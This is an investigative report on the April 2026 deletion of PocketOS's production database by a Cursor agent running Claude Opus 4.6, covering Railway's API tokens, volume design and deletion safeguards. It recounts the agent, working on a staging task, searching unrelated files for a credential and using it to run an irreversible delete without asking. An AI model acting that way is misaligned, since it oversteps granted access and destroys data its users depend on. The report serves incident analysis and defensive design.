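# The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026: a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 and the loss of a production system

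## The companies, the tools and the record of the incident

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. It was working on a test copy of PocketOS's software when it sent a delete command to Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems, and Railway's software carried out the command at once. The backups attached to the database also became unavailable. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on the social network X, that nobody had asked for a deletion. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy of its data, and Railway recovered the rest on Sunday.

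### The four companies

Car rental operators use PocketOS for most of their daily work, including reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Crane, the chief executive, writes that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". He describes PocketOS as a small business and gives no number of staff or customers. Some customers had subscribed for five years and others for less than 90 days, so the company is at least five years old. A company press release of 2 April, carried by TechBuzz News (2026), names the company as Pocket, of Lehi, Utah. It lists separate products for rental fleets, car clubs and vehicle auctions, and announces a new marketplace on which owners rent out their own cars. Crane used to rent out cars himself through Turo, an older marketplace of the same kind.

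The American company Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor can run on several models, including some of Anysphere's own. Crane had chosen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model came out in February, Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 4.6 for deeper coding work*, described it as the latest version of Anthropic's flagship, with improvements in planning and in long coding tasks.

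Crane also calls the model the flagship and "the best model the industry sells". That was slightly out of date, because Anthropic had announced Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, eight days before the deletion. Crane wanted to answer in advance the objection that PocketOS should have paid for a better model. The error does little to weaken that answer, because the company was using an expensive model that had been Anthropic's newest Opus until the week before.

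Railway rents out computing infrastructure, so a small company can run its software and databases without managing servers. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), it has a reputation for being friendlier than Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Railway's founder and chief executive is Jake Cooper. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a developer relations engineer at Railway, wrote the company's own account of the incident in the blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that Railway spent its first five years building for engineers, and that many newer customers now arrive through an AI agent and have a much wider range of experience.

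Anthropic built the model, Anysphere built the Cursor software that ran it, and Railway built the interface that accepted the delete command. PocketOS was a customer of Anysphere and Railway. Any argument about which safeguard failed has to start from which company controlled it, but several reports confuse these companies' roles. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor. For ABC News, Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, describes Cursor as Railway's code editor and presents the safeguards in Railway's blog post as ones that Cursor now uses.

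### How a coding agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or contact a server on its own. A coding agent combines a model with a program called a harness, which in this case was Cursor. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools for tasks such as reading a file, searching a folder, editing code or running a terminal command. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool request. A developer who types one sentence may therefore set off dozens of actions they didn't specify.

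The terminal is the most powerful of these tools because it lets an agent do nearly everything the developer could do from the same machine, including sending instructions to outside companies. The harness can wait for the user to approve each command, or it can run some or all commands automatically. Developers often let commands run automatically because approving every step removes much of the speed they wanted from an agent. Crane does not state in his post which commands Cursor was allowed to run without approval that afternoon, so it is unclear from the post whether anyone had the chance to refuse the deletion command.

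Software companies usually keep two versions of their system running. Production is the live version that customers use. Staging is a copy where developers test changes, so that mistakes don't affect customers. Railway calls each such set of running services an environment. The agent was working on a staging task when it deleted the production database.

A database stores an application's records, here the rental firms' bookings and customer accounts. On Railway, a database needs a volume, which is persistent storage attached to a service, comparable to a disk. Files that a service writes anywhere else are lost when the service restarts, as Railway explained to hoseajonas in *LOST DATA BY ACCIDENT, URGENT PLEASE HELP*, a thread on its support forum. Deleting the volume therefore deletes the database.

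An application programming interface (API) lets one program give instructions to another. A person can delete a volume on Railway through the company's website, which Railway calls the dashboard, and a program can send the same instruction to the API. Railway's API accepts an instruction if it comes with a valid token, a secret string that stands in for a login. The command that both Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce contains the address of Railway's API, a token, and the instruction volumeDelete followed by the identifier of one volume. The identifier is a string of letters and digits, so a person reading the command could not have told whether the volume belonged to staging or to production.

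### Timeline

- Friday 24 April: in the afternoon, the agent deleted the volume. Within ten minutes, by Crane's account, he had appealed publicly on X to Cooper and Abdelwahab, and Cooper had replied that such a thing should not be possible.
- Saturday 25 April: Crane published his post. By his count more than 30 hours had passed, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The post had more than 6.8 million views by the time of Leib's report on 29 April.
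- Sunday 26 April: Crane announced on X that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post with this news under the date of 27 April. It is probably the same post, displayed in a later time zone.
- Monday 27 April: Cooper wrote on X that Railway had been working on a product called Guardrails, and promised more the next day.
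- Tuesday 28 April: Railway published Abdelwahab's post, which announced that deletions through the API now wait 48 hours and can be undone in that time. Abdelwahab writes that the old behaviour lasted "until this week" and gives no exact day for the change.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A Cybersecurity News report, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, dates it to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but 25 April was a Saturday. The error probably comes from the date on Crane's post, which says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". Leib makes a similar mistake by calling Sunday the day after the incident.

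### Who reported what

Crane's post is the main source for what the agent did. He reproduces the command, omitting the token and most of the volume's identifier, and quotes what he presents as the agent's verbatim explanation. The account of the task, the error that interrupted it and the search that turned up a token comes entirely from him. He was well placed to know, since the agent was working for his company and he questioned it afterwards. He was also an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers and was asking reporters to get in touch. He wrote before the recovery, so his statements that three months of reservations were gone describe the situation on Saturday, not the final loss.

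Crane has since added to his account. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that when people on X said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". He told ABC News on 28 April that he remained "extremely bullish on AI" and had thought he was protected. The most detailed later source is a pair of video interviews with Sean Regan of the software company ServiceNow. According to ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, Crane shared his screen and went through the written rules he had given Cursor, the file that held the token, the record of the session and the deletion as it appeared in his Railway dashboard. This is better evidence than a retelling because an outsider saw the documents. But ServiceNow sells a product for controlling AI agents, and the article ends by recommending it. The article also quotes only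 a few phrases from the rules and the agent's explanation, and does not set out the session step by step.

Railway's evidence is Abdelwahab's post, a statement that Cooper gave to ABC News on 29 April and an email to Live Science. Railway could see what reached its own systems, and it confirms Crane's account that a volumeDelete request for a production volume arrived with a valid token and that the API ran it immediately with no way to undo it. The last point reflects badly on Railway, which makes its admission easier to believe. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway could not see that machine or the conversation in Cursor, so these statements presumably come from Crane and are not independent confirmation. The two accounts differ on tokens and backups, where Railway has its own reputation to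 defend.

Most press reports retell Crane's post, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence. A few contain new material, such as ABC's interview with Crane and its statement from Cooper.

The record contains almost nothing from Cursor or Anthropic. ABC News asked both for comment and Live Science asked Anthropic, but neither outlet printed a reply. After Railway's post, Tom's Hardware noted that it had seen nothing from either company about its part in the deletion. ServiceNow's article, written weeks later, contains no statement from them either. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, could probably explain how its approval settings work in a case like this, and Anthropic could probably say how often the model takes such steps.

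The largest gap in the public record is the full transcript of the session, which neither Crane nor Cursor has published. It would show the request that started the task, every command the agent ran and the time of each. Railway has not released its log of the API request. Without these records, an outsider cannot check how the agent came to delete the database or whether anyone was watching.

### The nine seconds

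The nine-second figure in nearly every headline also comes from Crane. He writes that the agent deleted the database and its backups in one API call and that "It took 9 seconds". Later in the post he blames his customers' trouble on "a 9-second API call". In both passages, the figure is the length of the call, from sending the command to getting Railway's answer. ACS similarly gives it as the time the deletion took. Notebookcheck applies it to the whole incident, "from start to finish", which would have to include the error in staging, the search for a token and the writing of the command.

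Crane's wording suggests the shorter event. The longer one is also hard to fit into nine seconds, because at each step the model must generate text and the harness must run a tool. Abdelwahab gives no duration, and without timestamps the question remains unresolved.

What a person could have done depends partly on what the nine seconds cover. Nobody could have stopped the command once it was sent, whether Railway took nine seconds to answer or one. But if the nine seconds cover only the call, the agent's search for a token came before them and may have lasted minutes. A developer following the session could then have seen the agent looking for credentials unrelated to its task. ServiceNow writes that agents worked much too fast for Crane to check their actions, which may be true, but the nine-second figure does not prove it.

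## From a staging credential error to a deleted production volume

Crane's post lists the agent's actions in order, from a staging task to an API request to Railway. Railway saw only the request, so the earlier steps are known only from his account.

### The sequence of actions

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging. Crane reports this without naming the task or giving the instruction that started it. In a later post, which a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, reproduces, he adds that Cursor was in Plan Mode, a setting meant to hold an agent to reading and planning.
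2. It ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch. A credential is a password, key or token that one program presents to another, and in a mismatch the other program expects a different one. Crane does not say which credential failed, and his post does not include the error message.
3. It chose to delete a Railway volume as a repair. Crane reports this too. The agent's written explanation agrees with him, but the agent produced that text after the deletion, in answer to his question. Whatever the model generated at the moment of choosing would be better evidence, and it is not public.
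4. It searched for an API token. In Crane's account the search came after the choice, because the agent needed a token to carry out the deletion. Another commenter on Hacker News goes further and writes that the agent already had a token, which blocked the deletion as it should. Crane's post contains nothing of the kind.
5. It found a token in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains (customers' own web addresses), and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab confirms the kind of token and calls it long-lived, but neither of them names the file.
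6. It sent the delete request, and Railway's API carried it out. PocketOS and Railway both confirm this step.

Press accounts such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* give the same order of events and rely on Crane's account. Some retellings add details, such as the claim in The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* that the agent decided to delete the volume "and recreate it". That is a sensible guess, since a staging database needs a disk, but Crane mentions only a deletion, and the published command doesn't create anything.

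### The API request

The agent used curl, a standard program for sending web requests from a terminal. Without the punctuation that curl needs, the command looks like this:

```
POST   [address of Railway's API]
Authorization: Bearer [token]
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

- The address is the same for every Railway customer, so it does not select a project or an environment.
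- The token stands in for a login, and "Bearer" means that Railway accepts it from whoever presents it.
- The operation is volumeDelete. Railway's API uses a query language called GraphQL, in which a "mutation" is a request that changes something.
- The volume ID selects the target. Crane published only its first eight characters.

The request has no field for a project, a service or an environment, so only the ID distinguishes a staging disk from a production disk.

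Abdelwahab prints the same command with the same omissions and introduces it as the one at the centre of Crane's post, so the exact wording comes from Crane.

### Volumes and volume instances

A Railway project contains services, such as a web server or a database, and environments, such as staging and production. Railway's guide *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* describes an environment as an isolated instance of every service in the project. The same database service can therefore exist in both staging and production, with different data in each.

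Volumes follow a similar pattern. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* defines a volume instance as a "volume in a specific environment". In the source code of Railway's command-line tool, a volume has an ID and a name, while each instance has a size, a state, a service that uses it and a mount path, which is the folder where that service finds the disk.

Railway staff explained the difference in mattijsdp's support thread, *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*. The user had tried to create a volume through the API without giving an environment ID. The API reported success, but no volume appeared. A staff member answered that such a request creates only the "volume concept", and that providing the environment ID creates an actual instance.

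One volume can have instances in several environments. According to the API description that mattijsdp quotes, leaving out the environment deploys the volume to all of them. In the same thread, a developer whose tool manages Railway projects from configuration files wrote that the tool relied on this behaviour, and Railway restored the behaviour. Glama's *Railway GraphQL Collection*, a copy of ready-made API requests, includes one that returns every instance of a given volume.

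In serendipity-sws's thread *Does "Delete Service" remove a service from all environments*, a customer asked whether removing a staging database could affect production, and a Railway employee answered that each environment's volume is independent.

### Whether volumeDelete reaches one environment or all

Railway's documentation does not address this directly. It says the operation permanently deletes "the volume and all its data", which could mean the data in every environment or could have been written with only one environment in mind.

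The design of Railway's API suggests that deleting a volume removes it from every environment. Railway's command-line tool sends both a volume ID and an environment ID when it attaches a volume to a service, detaches it or changes its mount path. When it renames or deletes a volume, it sends only the volume ID. A rename needs no environment ID because the name belongs to the volume as a whole, and deletion appears to work the same way.

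A customer's search of the API supports this. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon looked through the available operations and found none for deleting a single instance. meirelon later said they had mistaken a delayed deletion for a failed one, but that mistake does not affect the search. Railway does have another route, which the agent did not use. A user can prepare changes, including the removal of a database, and then commit them with the environment's ID, as a helper explained to aharrell in *Fried-Rice*.

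The command-line tool hides the difference. Its delete command has the user pick an environment and looks for the volume there, but then sends Railway only the volume ID. If volumeDelete does act on the whole volume, a user who had selected staging could delete production data as well, with no on-screen warning.

### Three explanations for the loss of production data

The agent was working in staging, but production data disappeared. The agent may have picked a volume that belonged only to production, which would point to a bad choice by the agent. Staging and production may have kept their data on one disk, which would point to a risky set-up at PocketOS. Or the two environments may have had separate disks under one volume ID, so that a single deletion removed both, which would point to an API that cannot limit a deletion to one environment.

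#### The agent picked the wrong volume

This takes only an ordinary mistake, and a Railway customer had reported one eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described a database service that would not start because two volumes were mounted at the same path. The customer ran volumeDelete on the one that held the production data. The case closely resembles the PocketOS deletion, including the attempted repair, but the customer describes the choice as their own and mentions no agent.

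Abdelwahab's wording is consistent with the agent having chosen the wrong volume. He writes that it called volumeDelete on "a production volume" and does not mention staging data or a shared ID. He also writes that environments prevent an action in one from affecting another. But a volume with instances in both staging and production is also a production volume, and Railway had little reason to draw attention to a flaw that let an action in one environment affect the other.

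#### Staging and production shared one disk

On Hacker News, a commenter called dpark stated as fact that staging and production used the same volume, and concluded that even a token limited to staging could have deleted it. Another commenter argued that the volume was shared because only one volume appears in the command and Crane complained of getting no warning about production data. A third wrote that the agent deleted a staging volume and that production was lost with it. All three were interpreting Crane's post and offered no evidence of their own.

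Staging and production probably did not literally share a disk. Railway's guide lists databases and volumes as separate in each environment. *Volumes*, an older Railway reference page, states that each service can have only one volume and that Railway prevents several deployments from using it at once, to avoid corrupting the data. These limits do not always hold, since antjanlaban's service had two volumes, but that service also failed to start.

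A more plausible way to share data is for staging software to connect to the production database, which it can do if its settings contain that database's public address. Railway's guide says that duplicating an environment copies its variables, except those the customer has sealed to keep them secret. A production address typed directly into an unsealed variable would therefore be copied too, and an agent that followed it from staging would reach the production disk. Crane's post gives no sign that PocketOS had made this mistake.

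#### One ID covered two separate disks

The agent's written explanation best fits the reading that the volume ID was shared across environments. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and added, "I didn't check if the volume ID was shared across environments." An agent that had picked the wrong disk would more naturally have described choosing a production volume by mistake. But the agent wrote only that it hadn't checked, which does not establish that the ID was shared. A model's account of its own past actions is also weak evidence in general.

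Evidence other than the agent's own words supports the explanation. Railway allows one volume to have instances in several environments, and volumeDelete takes no environment argument. But there is no proof that PocketOS's volume was shared between environments in this way. According to Railway's guide, databases in a duplicated environment get "their own volumes and data". Duplicating production would have produced a shared volume if this means new instances of the same volumes, but not if it means volumes with new IDs.

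The evidence slightly favors one ID covering two disks. That would explain how an agent working in staging could believe it was deleting a staging volume and still destroy production. It is almost as likely that the agent chose the wrong volume. A single shared disk is the least likely of the three explanations.

#### What would settle it

Railway could probably settle the question from its records of the volume. PocketOS could help by saying whether it lost its staging database too, which Crane does not mention.

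| Explanation | Environments with an instance of the volume | Staging data after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picked the wrong volume | Production only | Intact |
| Staging software used the production disk | Production only | Lost, because they were the production data |
| One ID covered two disks | Production and staging | Lost, along with the separate production data |

The session transcript would also help, because it could show where the agent got the volume ID. If the ID came from a list of staging volumes, the two environments almost certainly shared it. If it came from a list of every volume in the project, or from an old configuration file, a wrong choice by the agent becomes more likely. An outsider could test part of this by duplicating an environment on Railway, comparing the volume IDs and deleting one of the volumes, although Railway may have changed the behaviour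 since April.

### Why deleting a volume can look like a normal repair

Staging data are usually copies or test records, so losing them does little harm. When a staging database stops working, deleting and recreating it may be quicker than finding the fault.

Deleting the disk does fix some credential errors. The standard container image for Postgres, a widely used database, sets the password only when it starts with an empty disk. If a developer later changes the password in the service's settings, the database keeps the old one and rejects the application's connection. Deleting the disk and starting again makes the two passwords match. Crane does not name the database software or the credential, so this may not be the error the agent met, but it shows how a password problem can lead to a deleted disk.

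Replacement is routine in other tools. Alchemy, which creates Railway resources from code, updates a volume's mount path in place, but Alchemy's *Volume* says that changing the volume's environment or region "replaces" it. In tools of this kind, replacing a resource normally means creating a new one and deleting the old one.

Railway encourages developers to treat some environments as disposable. On the company's blog, Angelo Saraceno describes temporary environments in which an agent gets a full clone of staging with its own Postgres database and "can break things without fear". Railway removes the environment when the proposed code change closes. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), Cooper similarly said he wanted throwaway copies to be very cheap and easy to create. He also warned that an agent operating freely on production infrastructure, without a safe way to copy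 volumes, would eventually destroy the production database.

Deleting and recreating a disk is therefore reasonable when the disk is a copy and the deletion cannot affect anything else. The agent later wrote that it had confirmed neither condition.

### What a careful engineer would have done

A careful engineer would have started with the credential. The error message normally shows which program refused the connection, and the engineer could then compare the value staging sent with the value that program expected. Two possible causes can be fixed without deleting a disk. Railway leaves out sealed variables when it duplicates an environment, so a new staging environment can lack a secret that its services need. This is easy to check, and the engineer could fix it by entering the secret again. If the database held an old password, an administrator who could still log in could change it with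 one command.

If deletion still seemed necessary, the next step would be to find out what the volume ID referred to. Railway's command-line tool can list the volumes in an environment without changing anything. The list shows the project, the environment, the service that uses each volume and how much storage is in use, and an option adds the volume IDs.

How much this check would have helped depends on what went wrong. If the agent had picked a volume that belonged only to production, the ID would have been missing from the staging list, which should have been enough to stop the deletion. If one ID covered two disks, the ID would have appeared in the staging list beside a staging service, and everything would have looked correct. To catch the problem, the engineer would have had to know that one volume can have several instances and use the request that returns them all.

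The engineer would also have asked someone before deleting anything. Nobody had supplied a token for this job, so having to search unrelated files for one was a reason to stop. Asking Crane would have delayed a staging task by a few minutes.

The Railway customer serendipity-sws faced a similar choice but asked first. Their staging environment was a duplicate of production and contained a leftover copy of the live database service. They asked on Railway's forum whether deleting the copy could affect production. A Railway employee told them to use the delete option in the service's own settings while viewing staging, and to avoid the one in the project's settings, which deletes the service from every environment.

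## What the Railway API token allowed

The deletion went through because the agent's request carried a valid token. Crane writes that he had no warning that his token for custom domains could also delete volumes. Railway says the customer could have created a token with narrower access. Both statements can be true, because Railway's dashboard let customers limit where a token worked but not which operations it could perform.

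### Bearer tokens

Any person or program that presents a bearer token can use its permissions. A developer typing a command, a nightly script and an AI agent can all use the same token, and the service can't reliably tell them apart. Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API treated the agent's request like one from a CI pipeline, an automated process that tests and releases code. Railway could probably see that the request came from curl, but ordinary scripts use curl too.

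Crane knew the token was for domains, but its permissions weren't limited to them. According to Railway's documentation page *Public API*, customers' programs use the same API that runs Railway's dashboard. A program with a broad enough token can therefore do most of what the token's owner can do in the dashboard. A long-lived token keeps this access until someone deletes it, even if its owner has forgotten it.

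### Limits on place and limits on operations

A container scope limits where a token works, for example to a single project. An operation scope limits what the token can do there, for example by letting it manage domains but not delete volumes. *Scopes*, from the developer platform Appwrite, explains that a grant needs both a scope, which names an action, and the user's choice of projects, which determines where an app may perform it.

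A Railway account gives a user access to one or more workspaces, which teams share. Each workspace contains projects, and each project has its own environments. A token limited to one environment can do less harm than a token for the whole account, but unless it is also limited to certain operations, it may still be able to delete everything in that environment.

Some comparable companies already let customers limit a token to particular operations. Until 2024, a DigitalOcean token could either read all of a team's resources or both read and change all of them. DigitalOcean (2024) then added separate permissions for actions such as creating a virtual server or updating a firewall. In January 2026, Cloudflare (2026) introduced a permission for ending users' sessions that gives no wider power over an organisation's settings. According to Firerun's *Supabase Scoped Access Tokens Reach GA, and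 MCP Now Honors Them* (2026), the database host Supabase made its limited tokens generally available on 6 October 2026, more than five months after the PocketOS deletion. These tokens have separate read and write permissions for areas such as databases and storage.

Crane calls Railway's broad tokens "a 2015-era oversight". The dates from DigitalOcean and Supabase suggest that such tokens were still common well after 2015, although Railway was about two years behind DigitalOcean.

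### Crane's claims and Railway's answer

Crane writes that Railway does not limit tokens by operation, environment or resource, and that its API has no role-based access control, which would give a viewer fewer powers than an administrator. He says that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had four levels of access and that PocketOS's token had the broadest, which covers everything in a user's account.

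Crane is wrong about environments, because Railway's project tokens work in only one environment and existed before the incident. Around 2024, a user named pascal asked on Railway's support forum whether the API always required a token with access to all of a user's projects. Someone replied that project tokens worked too. The user had assumed otherwise because Railway's command-line tool used a differently named setting for each kind of token.

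His claim about roles is also too broad. In January 2026 Railway introduced OAuth sign-in. OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an app without giving it a password or a permanent key, and on Railway this access comes with a role.

Crane is right that the kind of token he had was not restricted to particular operations. In a 2026 support thread, *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, brezzy1337 reported that a token could create services but not delete them. A Railway employee answered that brezzy1337 must be using an OAuth token, because personal API tokens "bypass that check entirely". brezzy1337 also asked Railway for read-only tokens and lists of permitted operations. That request supports Crane's statement that customers had been asking for scoped tokens, although we cannot tell from two threads how many had asked.

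The published command allows a partial check of Railway's answer. Project tokens use the Project-Access-Token header, but the agent's request used "Authorization: Bearer", so its token was not a project token. Account, workspace and OAuth tokens all use the Bearer header, so the command can't confirm that the token had account scope. That claim depends on Railway, which could look the token up in its own records.

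Railway largely concedes the point about the missing warning. Abdelwahab writes that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest path gave the token more access than the work required. Railway (2026) had described a similar problem in January, three months before the deletion. It wrote that users connecting an outside service had to create a token with the right scope and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions".

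The "No workspace" option in the current form may add to the confusion. According to Railway's documentation, selecting it creates an account token, which works in every workspace the user belongs to. A customer could easily think the token works in none of them. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes the form as it looked when Crane used it, so it is unknown whether this label misled him.

Other customers also had trouble choosing a token. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao had not realised that account and workspace tokens were different until a helper explained that the task needed an account token. In *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, Railway's support bot told veveeavatar that some commands in Railway's command-line tool do not accept project tokens. A customer who starts with the narrowest token may therefore get errors that go away after switching to a broader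 one.

### Whether a narrower token would have prevented the deletion

Abdelwahab's claim that "The right scope existed" is doubtful for a token that only had to manage domains. Customers' web addresses normally point to the live service, so the narrowest suitable token would probably have been a project token for production, the environment that held the database. Railway's documentation does not state whether a project token can call volumeDelete. If it can, PocketOS could have picked the narrowest token available and still lost the volume.

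The table below applies Railway's documentation from December 2026, which describes the same four types of access that Abdelwahab listed in April.

| Type of access | Where it works | Limits on operations | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | Every workspace and project the user can reach | Only the user's own permissions | Yes; Railway states that the agent used one |
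| Workspace token | One workspace | None documented | Almost certainly, if the workspace contained PocketOS's project |
| Project token | One environment in one project | None documented | Probably, with a token for production; unclear with a token for staging |
| OAuth | Workspaces or projects the user selects | Viewer, member or admin role | Probably with an admin role, and probably not with a lower one |

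Railway's *Access groups* advises customers to treat having a workspace token as equivalent to being a workspace administrator. The token represents the workspace, not a person, so Railway can't apply an individual's permissions to it.

A project token for staging is harder to judge. Railway states that such a token can only authenticate requests to its own environment, which should protect a volume that exists only in production. But Railway's documentation does not explain what happens when someone uses a staging token to request deletion of a volume that exists in both environments.

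With OAuth, deleting a service requires an admin role, according to the Railway employee's reply to brezzy1337. The same rule probably applies to volumes, so a member role might have let PocketOS manage domains without being able to delete the database. But Railway designed OAuth for apps that act on behalf of users, so PocketOS would have had to register an app and build a sign-in process for what was probably a small script.

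A Railway customer could resolve much of this uncertainty by creating a test project and calling volumeDelete with a project token.

### Least privilege and the agent's search

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program should have only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. Railway applies this principle in an online guide for AI agents, which includes the instruction "Choose the narrowest token that does the job". PocketOS's token could do far more than manage domains and stayed valid between domain changes.

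The principle is harder to apply to a coding agent than to an ordinary script. A script uses the token its author gives it, but an agent with a terminal can usually open any file its developer can, so in practice it can do whatever the working tokens in those files allow. Giving the agent only staging credentials for a staging task offers little protection if it can open another file that contains a production token.

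Before coding agents, the main danger of an old token in a file was that an outsider might steal it. A colleague fixing a staging error would have had little reason to look for it. An agent can search thousands of files with one command, recognise a token from the surrounding text, and write a request that uses it. The token's permissions had not changed since Crane created it, but an agent was much more likely than a colleague to find it and use it for something else. So Crane can be right that he did not give the agent access to production, even though the agent had it.

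### Railway's MCP server

Railway's main alternative to tokens in files is a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. With MCP, an agent selects from a server's list of named tools instead of writing its own API request. Railway lists the hosted version in its changelog for 17 April 2026, a week before the deletion. Cody De Arkland wrote in the announcement on Railway's blog that agents could connect with "no token files on disk".

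The documentation that Railway published in May describes the sign-in:

1. The user's editor connects to the server.
2. Railway opens a browser window and asks the user to approve access.
3. The user selects the workspaces and projects that the agent may reach.
4. The editor receives a short-lived token, which it uses for the agent's requests.

Crane writes that Railway built its MCP server on the same authorization model as his token. That is inaccurate, because the server's OAuth sign-in has roles and lets users choose projects, and his token had neither feature. He was right that the token had no permissions for individual operations such as managing domains. The agent deleted the volume with a direct request to the API, not through the MCP server.

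Abdelwahab overstates the server's safety when he writes that, because the tools are predefined, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". In May the server had only seven tools, and none deleted a volume directly. But one passed plain-language requests to Railway's own AI agent, which had many more tools, and another applied prepared changes, which can include removing a database. Railway marks tools like these as destructive, but the user's editor determines whether the user has to approve their use.

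By December, Railway had expanded the list to about 60 tools, including one that deletes a service's backups. A version of the server that runs on the user's own computer also has a tool called remove_volume, which returns a preview and then requires a second request marked as confirmed. Crane had asked for confirmations that an agent could not complete by itself, but an agent could probably send this second request unless the editor stops and asks the user.

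The default sign-in has also changed. Most editors now connect through Railway's command-line tool and reuse its login session, which is stored on the user's computer. The tool's source code from about June shows that Railway requests admin access to workspaces and projects when a user logs in. Users no longer have to paste a permanent key into the editor's settings, but the computer still holds a credential that may have enough access to delete a database.

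### Other ways to protect credentials

If a developer keeps tokens in a password manager or the operating system's keychain instead of in ordinary files, a text search won't find a forgotten token. This protection is incomplete because a program needs the token when it runs, and an agent that can run the program may be able to get the token too. Agents also write secrets to disk. Railway's example prompts for its MCP server include one to have an agent download a project's environment variables, which often include passwords, and save them to a file.

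Short-lived tokens are a better safeguard against forgotten credentials. Trigger.dev, a platform for running background tasks, introduced tokens that expire after five minutes (Arderne, 2026, *Workload identity (OIDC)*). Each token identifies the project and environment it came from, so the receiving service can give staging fewer permissions than production. If Crane's token had expired this way, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it. But a short expiry would not stop an agent that can request a new token, because deleting a volume takes only a few seconds.

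Railway's OAuth access tokens last an hour. According to Railway's *Login & Tokens*, an app can also receive a refresh token, which lasts a year from issue and which the app exchanges for new access tokens. A refresh token in a file is therefore almost as dangerous as an API token with the same permissions. An app cannot use OAuth access to create a project token, because that token would keep working after the user had withdrawn the app's access, according to Railway's support bot in *OAuth deploy flow failing on project token creation*.

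On Railway's consent screen, the user approves a role and a set of projects in advance, not each action the agent later takes. The screen may not appear again if the user has already approved the same or broader access, according to Railway's *Scopes & User Consent*.

In Railway's standard set-up, an agent's actions appear under the user's name, and Railway advertises its agent tools with the phrase "It acts as you". If each agent had its own identity, a company could give it fewer powers than the developer using it and find its actions in the logs. The technical standards that Railway lists for its sign-in help a program find where to log in and how to obtain a token, but they leave Railway to decide which permissions exist and whether an agent has its own account.

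A customer could get part of the benefit by creating a second Railway user with a limited role, since an account token has only its owner's permissions. But in April this would not have stopped the agent from using Crane's token if it could still open the file that contained it.

Sandboxed file access limits the agent's search by having the harness or the operating system let it read only certain folders. The restriction must also cover terminal commands, or the agent can use one to print a file that its reading tool cannot open. A sandbox does not protect a secret stored in a permitted folder. Crane does not say whether the file with the token was in the same code repository as the task, so it is unclear whether a sandbox would have helped PocketOS.

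Introducing such controls can take a lot of work. After an attack in 2026, Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, stopped all non-critical code changes on 18 May. It let work resume on a repository only after fully reviewing it and moving it to short-term credentials with narrow permissions. The first repositories became eligible for work to resume eight days later. PocketOS presumably had far less code than Grafana Labs but also fewer people to review it.

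### Changes to Railway's tokens since April

In his post after the incident, Abdelwahab promised that Railway would make each token's level of access more obvious. None of the changelog titles through the end of May mentions token scopes. Railway's August guide for agents compares what each token can access and warns agents never to write a token into source code, though an agent can ignore the warning.

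On 21 October, Railway cancelled every user session and token in response to a breach of its own systems, a different failure that Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues describe in *Incident Report* (2026).

In November, Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026) announced that workspace administrators could see every workspace token, who had created it and when, and revoke any of them. Until then, only the person who created a token could do so. Railway also began recording in the workspace's audit log when these tokens were created or revoked. The change should help teams find forgotten workspace tokens, but the announcement does not mention account tokens, the kind that Railway says PocketOS's agent found.

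In December, Railway's documentation still listed account, workspace and project tokens, with no option to restrict any of them to particular operations. Customers still cannot create a token in the dashboard that only manages domains.

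## How Railway handled delete calls and backups

When a user deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and let the user undo the deletion. But a volumeDelete call to Railway's API removed the volume immediately. The agent used the API, and PocketOS's backups disappeared along with the volume.

### Deletion in the dashboard

Until August 2025, every volume deletion on Railway was final. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) announced a 48-hour grace period and gave examples of the mistakes it was meant to address, including selecting the wrong environment.

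Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, explains the process with simplified code:

1. The user prepares the deletion in the dashboard as a staged change, then commits it.
2. Railway's server checks that the user may access the environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass two-factor authentication, if they have set it up.
3. Railway gives the volume a deletion time 48 hours away and emails the project's administrators.
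4. The software waits until someone cancels the deletion or the time runs out.
5. If nobody cancels, Railway destroys the data on the machine that holds the volume and then clears its own records.

If an error interrupts this process, the software takes the volume off the deletion schedule. But by default, the function that starts the process deletes the volume immediately. It delays deletion only if the caller requests a delay and the request includes both a user and the ID of a staged change.

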